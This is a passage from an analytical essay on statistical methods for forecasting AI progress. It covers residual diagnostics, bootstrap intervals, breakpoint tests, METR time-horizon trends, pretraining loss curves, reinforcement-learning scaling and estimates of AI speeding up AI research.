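The problem can show up in the residuals. Granger and Newbold relied on the Durbin–Watson statistic, which divides the sum of squared changes between neighbouring residuals by the sum of squared residuals. It is about 2 when errors are independent and close to 0 when neighbouring residuals are nearly equal. When they regressed one random walk on another, unrelated one, it averaged 0.32. They argue that a low value shows that the equation is wrong, whatever its R². A value near 2 is less informative in a short series, because the test has little power with eight residuals.

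Their main advice is to analyse the changes from one period to the next as well as the levels. They cite a study of British consumption from 1947 to 1962 in which a regression on two economic series had an R² of 0.99. When the researcher used yearly changes instead, the R², adjusted for the number of variables, fell to −0.03, and the apparent relationship disappeared.

For a single trend, this means checking whether the average step is clearly different from zero. In the example, the average step is −0.2 seconds, with a standard error of 0.1/√7, or 0.038. The average is 5.3 times its standard error in size, well above the 2.45 required, so the decline is convincing even if the series is a random walk. The last four points contain only three steps. If those also averaged −0.2 and scattered by 0.1, the ratio would be 3.5, below the 4.3 required, and a forecaster could not rule out that editing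 times had no downward trend.

### Errors that the residuals do not show

An error that is the same for every point shifts the whole line without changing the residuals. If the timing software added 0.1 seconds per word in every year, the true line would reach one second per word half a year earlier than projected. None of the intervals calculated so far would include this error, because they are all based on how the points scatter around the line.

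In time-horizon data, much of the error is shared across models, because every model attempts largely the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. METR's researchers are more confident in this slope than in the horizon of any single model, because a task set that overstates one model's horizon tends to overstate the others' too. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, said he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's "true" horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The difference is 0.9 doublings, or nearly four months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

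Errors that differ between points show up in the residuals, but ordinary least squares, which METR's paper used, treats all points as equally reliable. Measured in doublings, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice as wide as its interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If measurement error were the only source of scatter, the best fit would weight each point by one over its error variance, and Opus 4.6 would count for less than a quarter as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But models also have real differences from the trend that more precise testing would not remove, so full weighting would overcorrect.

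A further problem with a frontier series is that it can only rise. Suppose 33 models were equally good and their scores differed only by luck. The first would automatically set a record, the second would set one with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. These probabilities add up to an expected total of about 4 records. A plot of only the record-setters would therefore show progress even though the models were no better than one another.

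METR's original data contain 17 record-setters among 33 models, far too many for luck alone, so the progress is real. But a model that scores above its true ability is more likely to set a record, so the frontier points are somewhat too high on average. A constant excess would not change the slope, but measurement errors are larger near the top of the test, so the excess may grow and steepen the line. Shared tasks limit this effect, since an easy task set raises the old record as well as the new score.

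The actual frontier rises in steps, staying flat until a better model appears. A line through the record-setting points runs along the outer corners of the steps, so on most dates it is above the best model available. The line estimates how good a new record-setting model would be if one came out on a given date. The random-walk interval needs adjusting too, because its lower part may include values below the current record, and the frontier cannot fall.

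### What a bootstrap covers

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. For each resample, METR draws task families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and recalculates the horizon. METR's paper uses 10,000 resamples and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

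Resampling whole families first is important because a model tends to get similar results on similar tasks. With 228 tasks and eight attempts at each, a model makes 1,824 attempts. If these were all independent, a measured success rate of 50% would have a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. If all attempts at the same task had the same result, the standard error would be 3.3 points, and if all attempts in the same family did, it would be 5.6 points. Nguyen and Fithian found that attempts at the same task mostly have the same result, but they add that this does not necessarily make METR's estimated success curves wrong.

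The resulting interval covers the choice of tasks, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies as the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Other sources are outside the interval:

- **Task lengths.** The bootstrap treats the human working time for each task as exact.
- **The success curve.** Reasonable alternatives to METR's S-shaped curve reduce recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.
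- **The kind of task.** Resampling can repeat or omit existing tasks, but it cannot produce the untidy office work that the set never contained.
- **The future.** Nothing in the procedure allows for a different growth curve or a change in the trend.

METR finds that reasonable changes to the analysis usually leave a model's horizon inside its published interval. This is reassuring about the published levels, but it is true partly because the intervals are so wide. Most of the changes would lower recent horizons, and the intervals do not reflect that.

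Resampling tasks does not account for the scatter of the models, so it does not show how the slope would have changed if developers had released slightly different ones. For a trend, this may be the most important omission. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, instead resamples METR's frontier models 10,000 times, refits the line each time and records when it reaches a working day, week, month and year. Its ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and it states that they do not include uncertainty in METR's task sample. They also have the weakness that Franz describes, because percentiles of resampled dates are always finite, even when the slope is too uncertain to set a latest date.

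METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. Across that interval, the time horizon would take between 17 and 26 months to grow from Claude Opus 4.5's level to one working month. METR published no interval for its 89-day doubling time since 2024, which is based on fewer models.

The slope formula gives a rough idea of the scatter between models. METR lists both old and revised estimates for some models, and six of these set records within that list: the two versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A line fitted to the logarithms of their revised horizons gives a doubling time of 137 days, with a 95% interval from 106 to 192 days. The upper end is a month longer than in METR's interval, although this calculation treats the models' errors as independent.

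Adding the uncertainty from tasks to the uncertainty from models would count some errors twice, because chance results on particular tasks also move individual models off the line. A forecaster can avoid this by resampling tasks and models together, using the same draw of tasks for every model so that errors the models share remain correlated.

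## Choosing which data to fit and testing for a change of slope

A forecast's intervals account for the scatter within the chosen data but omit the uncertainty about which data to fit. For METR's time horizon, the choice of data can move the forecast date for reaching a threshold by more than a year, because growth has been faster in recent years than in earlier ones.

### How much the starting year matters

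In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three starting years. The table applies each one for two years, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025.

| Data since | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in two years | Horizon in November 2027 | Reaches one working month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 | 13-fold | 70 hours | July 2028 |
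| 2023 | 131 days | 5.6 | 48-fold | 250 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 8.2 | 300-fold | 1,600 hours | February 2027 |

By late 2027, the slowest trend gives tasks of less than two working weeks and the fastest gives tasks of more than nine months.

The original tasks show the same pattern, with doubling times of 196, 165 and 109 days, so METR's change of task set does not explain this spread. The start date matters much more than uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Moving the start from 2023 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by a third, while allowing for that uncertainty changed it by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

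The three windows also overlap. The fit since 2019 includes the recent years of faster growth, so growth before 2024 was probably slower than one doubling every 196 days.

### Long and short windows

A long window gives a precise slope, but if the pace has changed, that slope averages the old and new paces. A short window leaves out the old pace but gives a less precise slope because it has fewer points.

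Suppose an evaluator measures a capability every six months for five and a half years, which gives 12 points. The capability grows by two doublings a year for the first three and a half years and by four a year after that. Individual measurements scatter around this trend by half a doubling. A forecaster could estimate the current slope by fitting a line to all 12 points or only to the latest ones. The typical error in the table combines the standard error with the error from including points from the slower period.

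| Latest points used | Average fitted slope | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.6 | 0.08 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Fitting the full series gives the least accurate estimate of the slope, even though it has the smallest standard error. The bend would enlarge the residuals, but a 95% interval calculated from them would still run from about 2.3 to 3.0, well below the true slope. Fitting the last five points works best here because they include all the data from the change onwards and none from before it. If the scatter were twice as large, fitting six points would work slightly better, because the extra precision would outweigh the error from including one point from before the change.

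In practice, a forecaster doesn't know whether or when the pace changed. Starting the fit where the chart begins to look steeper is a way of searching for a change by eye, and the usual standard error doesn't account for that search. Publishing the slope for several starting dates, as METR did, at least lets readers see how much the slope depends on the date chosen.

### Which models to include

A forecast from the long window can be much too low if the recent pace continues. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) fitted an exponential to METR's 80% time horizons for 2019 to 2025 and extended it to 2030. With a doubling time of about seven months, it projected AI roughly 200 times as capable as GPT-5, meaning able to complete tasks 200 times as long. Extrapolating over the same period with the doubling time since 2023 would give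 a factor of more than 5,000, and with the one since 2024, more than 300,000. These two larger factors assume that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons, which was roughly true in METR's first data.

Selecting models by company also changes the slope. A line through the four OpenAI models in METR's list of revised estimates gives a doubling time of 135 days, and a line through the three Claude models gives 113 days. The difference may reflect release dates more than companies, since the Claude models all came out in 2025 and the OpenAI models go back to 2023, but seven models are too few to tell.

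A frontier series makes this selection automatically, because it follows whichever company is ahead. On nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. A forecaster who noticed both accelerations might conclude instead that the industry's pace had doubled twice, to four times the original.

The choice of which models to include can also change what kind of break the data seem to contain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI, first with only public models, then with only Opus models, and then with only the largest model family at each date. METR had argued in its assessment of Anthropic that a one-time jump was not the whole explanation. dprkay found that a jump when Mythos, a larger model family, arrived fits well if the slope afterwards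 is also 1.63 times as steep.

In a forecast, a five-point jump brings every later threshold forward by about two months if scores rise 29 points a year, the recent trend on METR's chart. A steeper slope brings distant thresholds forward by more than near ones.

### Fitting a line with one bend

To test for a change of slope, an analyst can fit two straight segments that meet at a breakpoint τ:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

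Before the breakpoint τ, the last term is zero and the slope is b. After it, the slope changes by c, to b + c. If the analyst fixes τ in advance, ordinary least squares gives a, b and c. Otherwise, a program tries many values of τ and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Analysts normally exclude dates near either end, because a line segment can fit almost any two measurements.

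A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the question is whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The F statistic compares the improvement with the remaining scatter:

F = (SSR of the straight line − SSR of the bent line) / (SSR of the bent line / (n − 3))

SSR is the sum of squared residuals and n is the number of points. In a long series with independent errors, F exceeds 3.84 5% of the time if the slope never changed and the analyst chose the break date beforehand.

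Searching for the best break date invalidates that threshold, because the search picks the largest F from many candidates. Donald Andrews derived corrected thresholds in 1993. If one coefficient might change anywhere in the middle 70% of a long series, F has to exceed about 8.7 instead of 3.84, which means the estimated change must be about 2.9 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. An analyst who searched for the date but used the ordinary threshold would find a break in roughly a third of series that had none. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks, with a test of whether each additional break improves the fit by more than chance would.

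These thresholds are for long series without a trend. The correct value is different for a trend line whose segments must meet, and for a series of a dozen points. To find it, an analyst can simulate thousands of straight-line series with the same dates and scatter as the real one, search each for its best breakpoint, and count how often F is at least as large as in the real data.

Analysts often use a simpler comparison, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty of ln n for each extra parameter. The bend adds two parameters, c and τ. For a series of 11 points, the number of record-setting models in METR's revised data, BIC favours the bent line if the bend reduces the sum of squared residuals by 35%, which corresponds to an F of 4.4. The ordinary test requires an F of 5.3 with 11 points, even when the break date is fixed in advance, so BIC can favour a bend that would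 fail that test.

Lasting shocks make false breaks even more likely, because a run of steps that are large by chance in a random walk with drift looks like a steeper slope. In the 12-point example, the change from two to four doublings a year would typically be 5.5 standard errors if the errors were independent, but only 3.2 if the series were a random walk whose six-monthly steps had a standard deviation of half a doubling. In that case, even after the faster pace had lasted two years, the change would barely pass the threshold of 2.9 standard errors required after searching for a break, and the proper threshold for such a short series may be higher.

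### The acceleration of 2024

The best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of Epoch AI's data, which run to December 2025, as in the two years before. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 and estimates the acceleration at 90%. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, which it dates to October 2024.

The size of the ECI acceleration is sensitive to the early models. From GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the record rose from 127.3 to 154.0, or by 16.6 points a year. The earlier pace depends on where the comparison starts:

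| Start of the earlier period | Score | Points a year until April 2024 | Later pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM, December 2021 | 109.0 | 7.9 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 118.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 times |

Moving the start date by three months nearly doubles the apparent acceleration. These rates use only the first and last models, and a line fitted to every record would be less sensitive to the start date. But the early scores are very uncertain, with intervals of 89 to 116 for GLaM and 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5. Both rows clearly show a faster pace after April 2024, but it is unclear how much faster it is than the earlier pace.

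The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is some evidence that the acceleration was real. The evidence would be stronger if the two series were independent, but they include many of the same models, so an unusually good model or an unusually long gap between releases would affect both. Epoch AI later found an acceleration in three of four measures. A single straight line was the best fit for the fourth, which comes from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

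Resampling shows roughly how well METR's data determine the date of the break in slope. Repeatedly removing a random fifth of the record-setting models and refitting the two segments gives a median breakpoint in late April 2024. Half the estimates are between late February and early May, and 95% are before mid-May. OpenAI did not release o1-preview, its first reasoning model, until September.

This seems to show that the acceleration began before reasoning models, but the method probably makes the date look more certain than it is. Each sample omits only a fifth of the data, so the samples overlap heavily, and an ordinary average would vary only half as much across them as across independent samples. The estimated dates also extend much further back than forward, with 5% at or before the start of 2023.

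The fit also requires the two segments to meet, which is a problem if the horizon jumped. Suppose the horizon doubled twice a year until September 2024, then doubled all at once and went on doubling four times a year. Extended backwards, the new line would meet the old one in March 2024, six months before anything changed. A fit that does not allow for a jump would therefore tend to date the break too early.

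### The 2026 break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's loss figures bend more sharply than either of those series, but they include few models after the bend. The first of Cotra and Denain's two segments falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026, and the second falls by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss uses natural logarithms. Reversing the calculation therefore gives the typical probability that a model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 corresponds to 40%, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

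The slow segment was not very straight. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. By Epoch AI's release dates, that drop of 0.08 took one year, which is half the pace after the 2026 break. If we instead date GPT-3.5 to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the drop took less than four months, which is faster than the pace after the break. Progress then almost stopped. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports losses between 0.902 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with steady improvement resuming from GPT-5.3.

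Seven of the 13 models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2) came out before February 2026. At most six models therefore seem to determine the new slope, which covers about nine months. Cotra and Denain also left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

Six points over nine months give only a rough slope. GPT-4.5 and o3 came out within two months of each other, but their losses were 0.876 and 0.904, so a scatter of about 0.015 around the line is plausible. With that scatter and six models evenly spaced over the nine months, the 95% interval for the slope would be about 0.156 ± 0.066 a year. At slopes in that range, a further fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take three to eight months. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation assumes independent errors and doesn't account for the search for the breakpoint.

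Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for the acceleration as four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. The ratio of the new slope to the old is unstable because the old slope is close to zero. If the new slope is 0.156, an old slope of 0.039 gives a factor of four and one of 0.016 gives a factor of about ten. A forecast that starts from the latest model depends only on the new slope, so this uncertainty does not affect it.

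METR also points out that neither the ECI nor its own capability index shows a break at the same time. In a December research note, its researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, for example by reasoning for longer, and that gains in this skill can raise benchmark scores while hardly changing the loss. METR hypothesizes that if OpenAI's earlier models improved mainly in this way and the newer ones mainly in pretraining, the loss could bend sharply while the benchmark trend stayed straight.

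Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide some support. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, fitted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models to their release dates and the losses of their base models. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. Loss and capability can therefore diverge considerably, though closed models may behave differently.

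Mowshowitz also mentions a concern about the measurements, that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens from the same text, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss per token about 5% higher, roughly 0.96 instead of 0.91. This could hide real progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which would make the old slope too shallow and exaggerate the acceleration, but it would not produce the fall after February 2026.

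The philosopher Toby Ord raised another possibility, that newer models do better on OpenAI's test text because it is code and developers now train more on code. Ivanov found that measuring loss on web text or miscellaneous text instead of code made little difference to the main result for open models, but this is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out text.

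### Whether the new slope will last

Even if the change of slope is real, the steeper trend may be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the delayed gains together, after it fixed the problems, applied the research it had accumulated and used computing power it already had for several larger training runs in quick succession. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

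A backlog spread over several releases looks like a new slope until it runs out. The average slope over the whole period roughly estimates the underlying pace. The loss fell from 0.91 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.76 with the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, which gw's dates would place around September 2026. That is 0.043 a year, about twice the old slope and just over a quarter of the new one. The next fall, to 0.70, would take 1.4 years at that pace and less than five months at the new slope.

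The average may not be the right pace for the future either. OpenAI may have made lasting improvements to its research as well as clearing a backlog, and Mowshowitz notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the unreleased internal model. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI thinks another large burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

Plotting the loss against computing power, as Raschka would like to see, could help separate these explanations. If the loss kept falling along its old path as computing power increased, the bend over time would mean that OpenAI had scaled up its training runs faster. If the loss fell below that path, the training methods had improved, though the plot couldn't show whether the improvements were recent or had accumulated over two years. The next few models would test this more directly, because the slope should become shallower again if the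 improvements came from a backlog.

### Anthropic's loss curve

In December 2026, Kaplan published a second series, Anthropic's pretraining loss. Faisal reports that the series runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models, and that the most capable system in use inside the company has the lowest loss.

The two companies' losses cannot be compared directly, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Loss is lower on predictable text, and loss per piece is usually lower when the tokenizer splits text into more pieces. An Anthropic model with a loss of 0.8 could therefore be better or worse than an OpenAI model with the same loss. The slopes cannot be compared directly either, but the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one can be compared approximately. This ratio would be the same on both scales if they were linearly related, but losses on two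 kinds of text may not be.

According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, as we would expect from gw's explanation if Anthropic had no two-year backlog. But a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain an acceleration at Anthropic, so if Anthropic's weaker acceleration is real, something else must have contributed.

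## Asking what drives the trend

A line fitted to measurements over time shows that AI models have been changing, but not what is changing them. Developers improve models with computing power, data and research, and the line stays straight only while the combined effect of those inputs grows at a steady pace. A forecaster can't tell from past measurements that an input is about to run out, because developers still had more of it each year when they built the measured models. If forecasters identify the inputs and estimate how much each contributes, they can ask how much longer each one can grow.

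### Exponential inputs behind a straight line

Translated offered a hypothesis about why editing times had fallen so steadily. Each further step in quality takes exponentially more resources than the one before, and the resources have also grown exponentially. If C stands for the resources, then

y = a − b ln C

and each doubling of C shortens editing time by the same amount, b ln 2. If C starts at C₀ and grows at a steady rate g, then ln C = ln C₀ + gt, and

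y = (a − b ln C₀) − bgt

This is a straight line with slope −bg. Halving g halves the slope, so a fall from 2 seconds per word to 1 takes ten years instead of five.

Translated named three inputs. It said that computing power doubled every two years and the number of translated words grew 6.2% a year, and it cited OpenAI's finding that training took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. These correspond to yearly growth rates of 0.35, 0.06 and 0.54. If the three inputs multiply, which is only one way they might combine, g is 0.95. With editing time falling by 0.2 seconds a year, each doubling of resources then saves about 0.15 seconds.

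| Input that stops growing | g | Fall in editing time (seconds a year) | Years from 2 seconds to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Translated words | 0.89 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| Computing power | 0.60 | 0.13 | 7.9 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.41 | 0.09 | 11.6 |

Translated's figures make the hypothesis plausible but do not test it. They are general growth rates, not records of the inputs to its own engines, and OpenAI measured the 44-fold gain on image recognition, not translation. Even accurate records would prove little if the inputs had grown at a constant percentage rate, because ln C would then be a straight line in time, and editing time would fit it exactly as well as it fits the date. The data determine only the product bg, not b and g separately.

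A proper test needs inputs that vary independently of the date. For example, translators could edit the output of several translation engines in the same year, with each engine trained on a different amount of data. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn came close to this by deliberately weakening their engines.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran such an experiment on small language models. They took publicly available training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, including new methods with old data and vice versa. At their largest training budget, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.

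Together these gains come to about 44-fold, which happens to be the same factor that Translated cited. Data accounts for two-thirds of the growth rate, so if data stopped improving, efficiency would grow by about 24% a year instead of 88%. Patel and Han have no particular reason to expect this, but they point out that nobody is producing another internet's worth of text and that they did not test whether machine-written text can fill the gap. They also warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that better methods have mainly made larger training runs possible, an effect their experiment could not show.

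### Reinforcement learning since 2024

The growth in time horizons has a similar explanation. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, cites research by Whitfill and colleagues showing that computing power and time horizons had both grown three- to fourfold a year. The post says that since 2024 horizons have grown about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.5 months, but spending on computing power has not sped up to match. It attributes the faster growth to developers scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeded.

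Developers could scale up reinforcement learning quickly because it started as a tiny share of training. Suppose total training compute (the amount of calculation) grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning takes 1% of it. If the share rises to 10% in the first year and 50% in the second, compute for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold and then 20-fold. In the third year it can grow at most eightfold, even if pretraining stops. Once reinforcement learning uses all the compute, it can grow only as fast as the total.

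The post therefore expected the seven-month doubling time to return by 2027. Two years at the faster pace would make horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. That gain equals roughly two years of ordinary progress, but developers could not repeat it. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3-hour horizon in November 2025, horizons would reach one month around May 2027 if the fast pace lasted, around September 2027 if the pace halved at the end of 2026, and in October 2028 if they doubled every seven months throughout.

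Two findings by Epoch AI support this account. Reasoning models started out better than other models and improved two to three times as fast. The three measures that accelerated also concentrate on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. WeirdML, which did not accelerate, tests models under restrictions that recent training had not focused on. However, it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. At about the same time, developers also began letting models reason at much greater length before answering, and Epoch AI could not separate the effect of this from that of the training.

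Scaling up reinforcement learning also produced less than some people expected. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that it might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. At the time, GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours on METR's tasks. Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically, and saw no very large jumps despite much more reinforcement learning and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

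In early 2026, some evidence suggested that the slowdown had begun. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noted that 80% horizons had risen rapidly until o3 and then seemed to return to their earlier slope, at a higher level. The 50% horizons had kept rising quickly, but some METR staff suspected that measurement noise had inflated the latest estimates.

The expected slowdown did not come in the rest of 2026. Starting from 5.3 hours, doubling every seven months would give 17 hours after a year, and doubling every 3.5 months would give 57. By November, models had reached about 40 hours, a working week, which is much closer to the faster path on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks. Steady progress also does not prove that reinforcement learning was still responsible. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute is now so high that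 it may be impossible to double again, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February.

### When one driver stands still

Models that share a pretraining loss show how far other kinds of training can raise capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists losses alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

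| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points in 11 months while the loss barely changed. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which had a clearly lower loss but no reasoning training, scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. A forecaster watching only the score could not have known that its rise depended on a single driver.

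These differences don't give a general rate for converting loss into points. If a fall of 0.028 in the loss always added 10 points, then OpenAI's rate since February 2026, a fall of 0.156 a year, would add 56 points a year from pretraining alone. The record on Epoch AI's index rose only 16.6 points a year in 2024 and 2025, and METR found no break in that index matching the one in the loss.

The two drivers may also depend on each other. Pachocki describes most other techniques as "harnessing" intelligence that pretraining creates. If he is right, reinforcement learning brings smaller and smaller gains on a given base model, and a better base makes the gains larger again. That would help explain why progress continued in 2026 even if the share of compute for reinforcement learning could hardly grow. The four models in the table are not enough to test this, because none combines GPT-4.5's base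 with o3's training.

One advantage of pretraining loss for forecasters is that developers know it before they finish training a model. Kaplan says it can be used to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. Anthropic's figures already include an unreleased model from November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that this model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

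### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI itself speeds up research, a trend can steepen without extra computing power or staff. The most detailed evidence for this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

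According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4.

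METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In that case, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, which is less compute than people tend to assume.

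Outsiders cannot check the judgment about AI's role, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up competitors. METR's access makes its judgment worth more than an outsider's reading of the chart, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. dprkay points out that one Anthropic researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which the company redacted, and that two of the 11 researchers quoted mentioned hiring.

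Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and no other change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. Including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

### From a doubled pace to a compounding one

Doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' speed. Cotra (2026) works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment and saw only its public version.

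A model's capability depends on how much compute goes into training it and how efficiently the training uses that compute. If compute grows at rate c and efficiency at rate e, the total rate of progress is c + e. If c stays the same, doubling the total requires efficiency to grow at 2e + c. That is three times its old rate if c and e were equal, and 2.5 times if e was twice c. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

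Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If experiment compute stays on its earlier trend, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that a roughly tenfold speed-up is now needed. This is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report, though people may misjudge their own productivity.

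An earlier post from Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), estimated that a fourfold speed-up for researchers would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast. Cotra's simple formula gives a similar result, 1.5 to 1.7. At the time, the post described a fourfold speed-up as very unlikely.

Better models speed up the research that produces still better models. If this acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The timing depends heavily on how much progress is needed to double the pace again, which is unknown. Suppose the pace is now twice the old one and doubles again each time models make as much progress as they used to make in two years. The next doubling then takes 8.7 months, the one after that 4.3 months, and the curve becomes infinite after about 17 months. If each doubling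 needs only one year's worth of progress at the old pace, the curve becomes infinite in less than nine months. If each needs four years' worth, it takes almost three years. Anthropic's data contain at most one doubling of the pace, so they provide almost no evidence of how much progress the next would need.

Compounding is not inevitable either. As ideas get harder to find, Anthropic needs a larger and larger boost from AI to keep up the doubled pace. If researchers stayed ten times as fast as before, progress would gradually slow again.

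### One speed-up each

nostalgebraist asks why the same kind of change should have two different causes. People attributed OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 to reinforcement learning for reasoning, because coding agents were not yet good enough to explain it, but many now attribute Anthropic's, in late 2025, to coding agents. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later.

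The Sonnet scores lend this some support. From Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's models gained 10 points in eight months, or 15 a year, while their loss stayed nearly constant. OpenAI's models gained points at a rate of 24 a year from GPT-4o to o3. Anthropic was already benefiting from the later stages of training, but more slowly than OpenAI, which would leave room for a bigger gain afterwards.

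METR's finding about training compute does not clearly exclude this explanation. Total compute can grow at its usual rate while the compute used for reinforcement learning grows much faster. METR had access to compute figures for each kind of training, so it may have ruled this out, but the published evidence does not show that it did.

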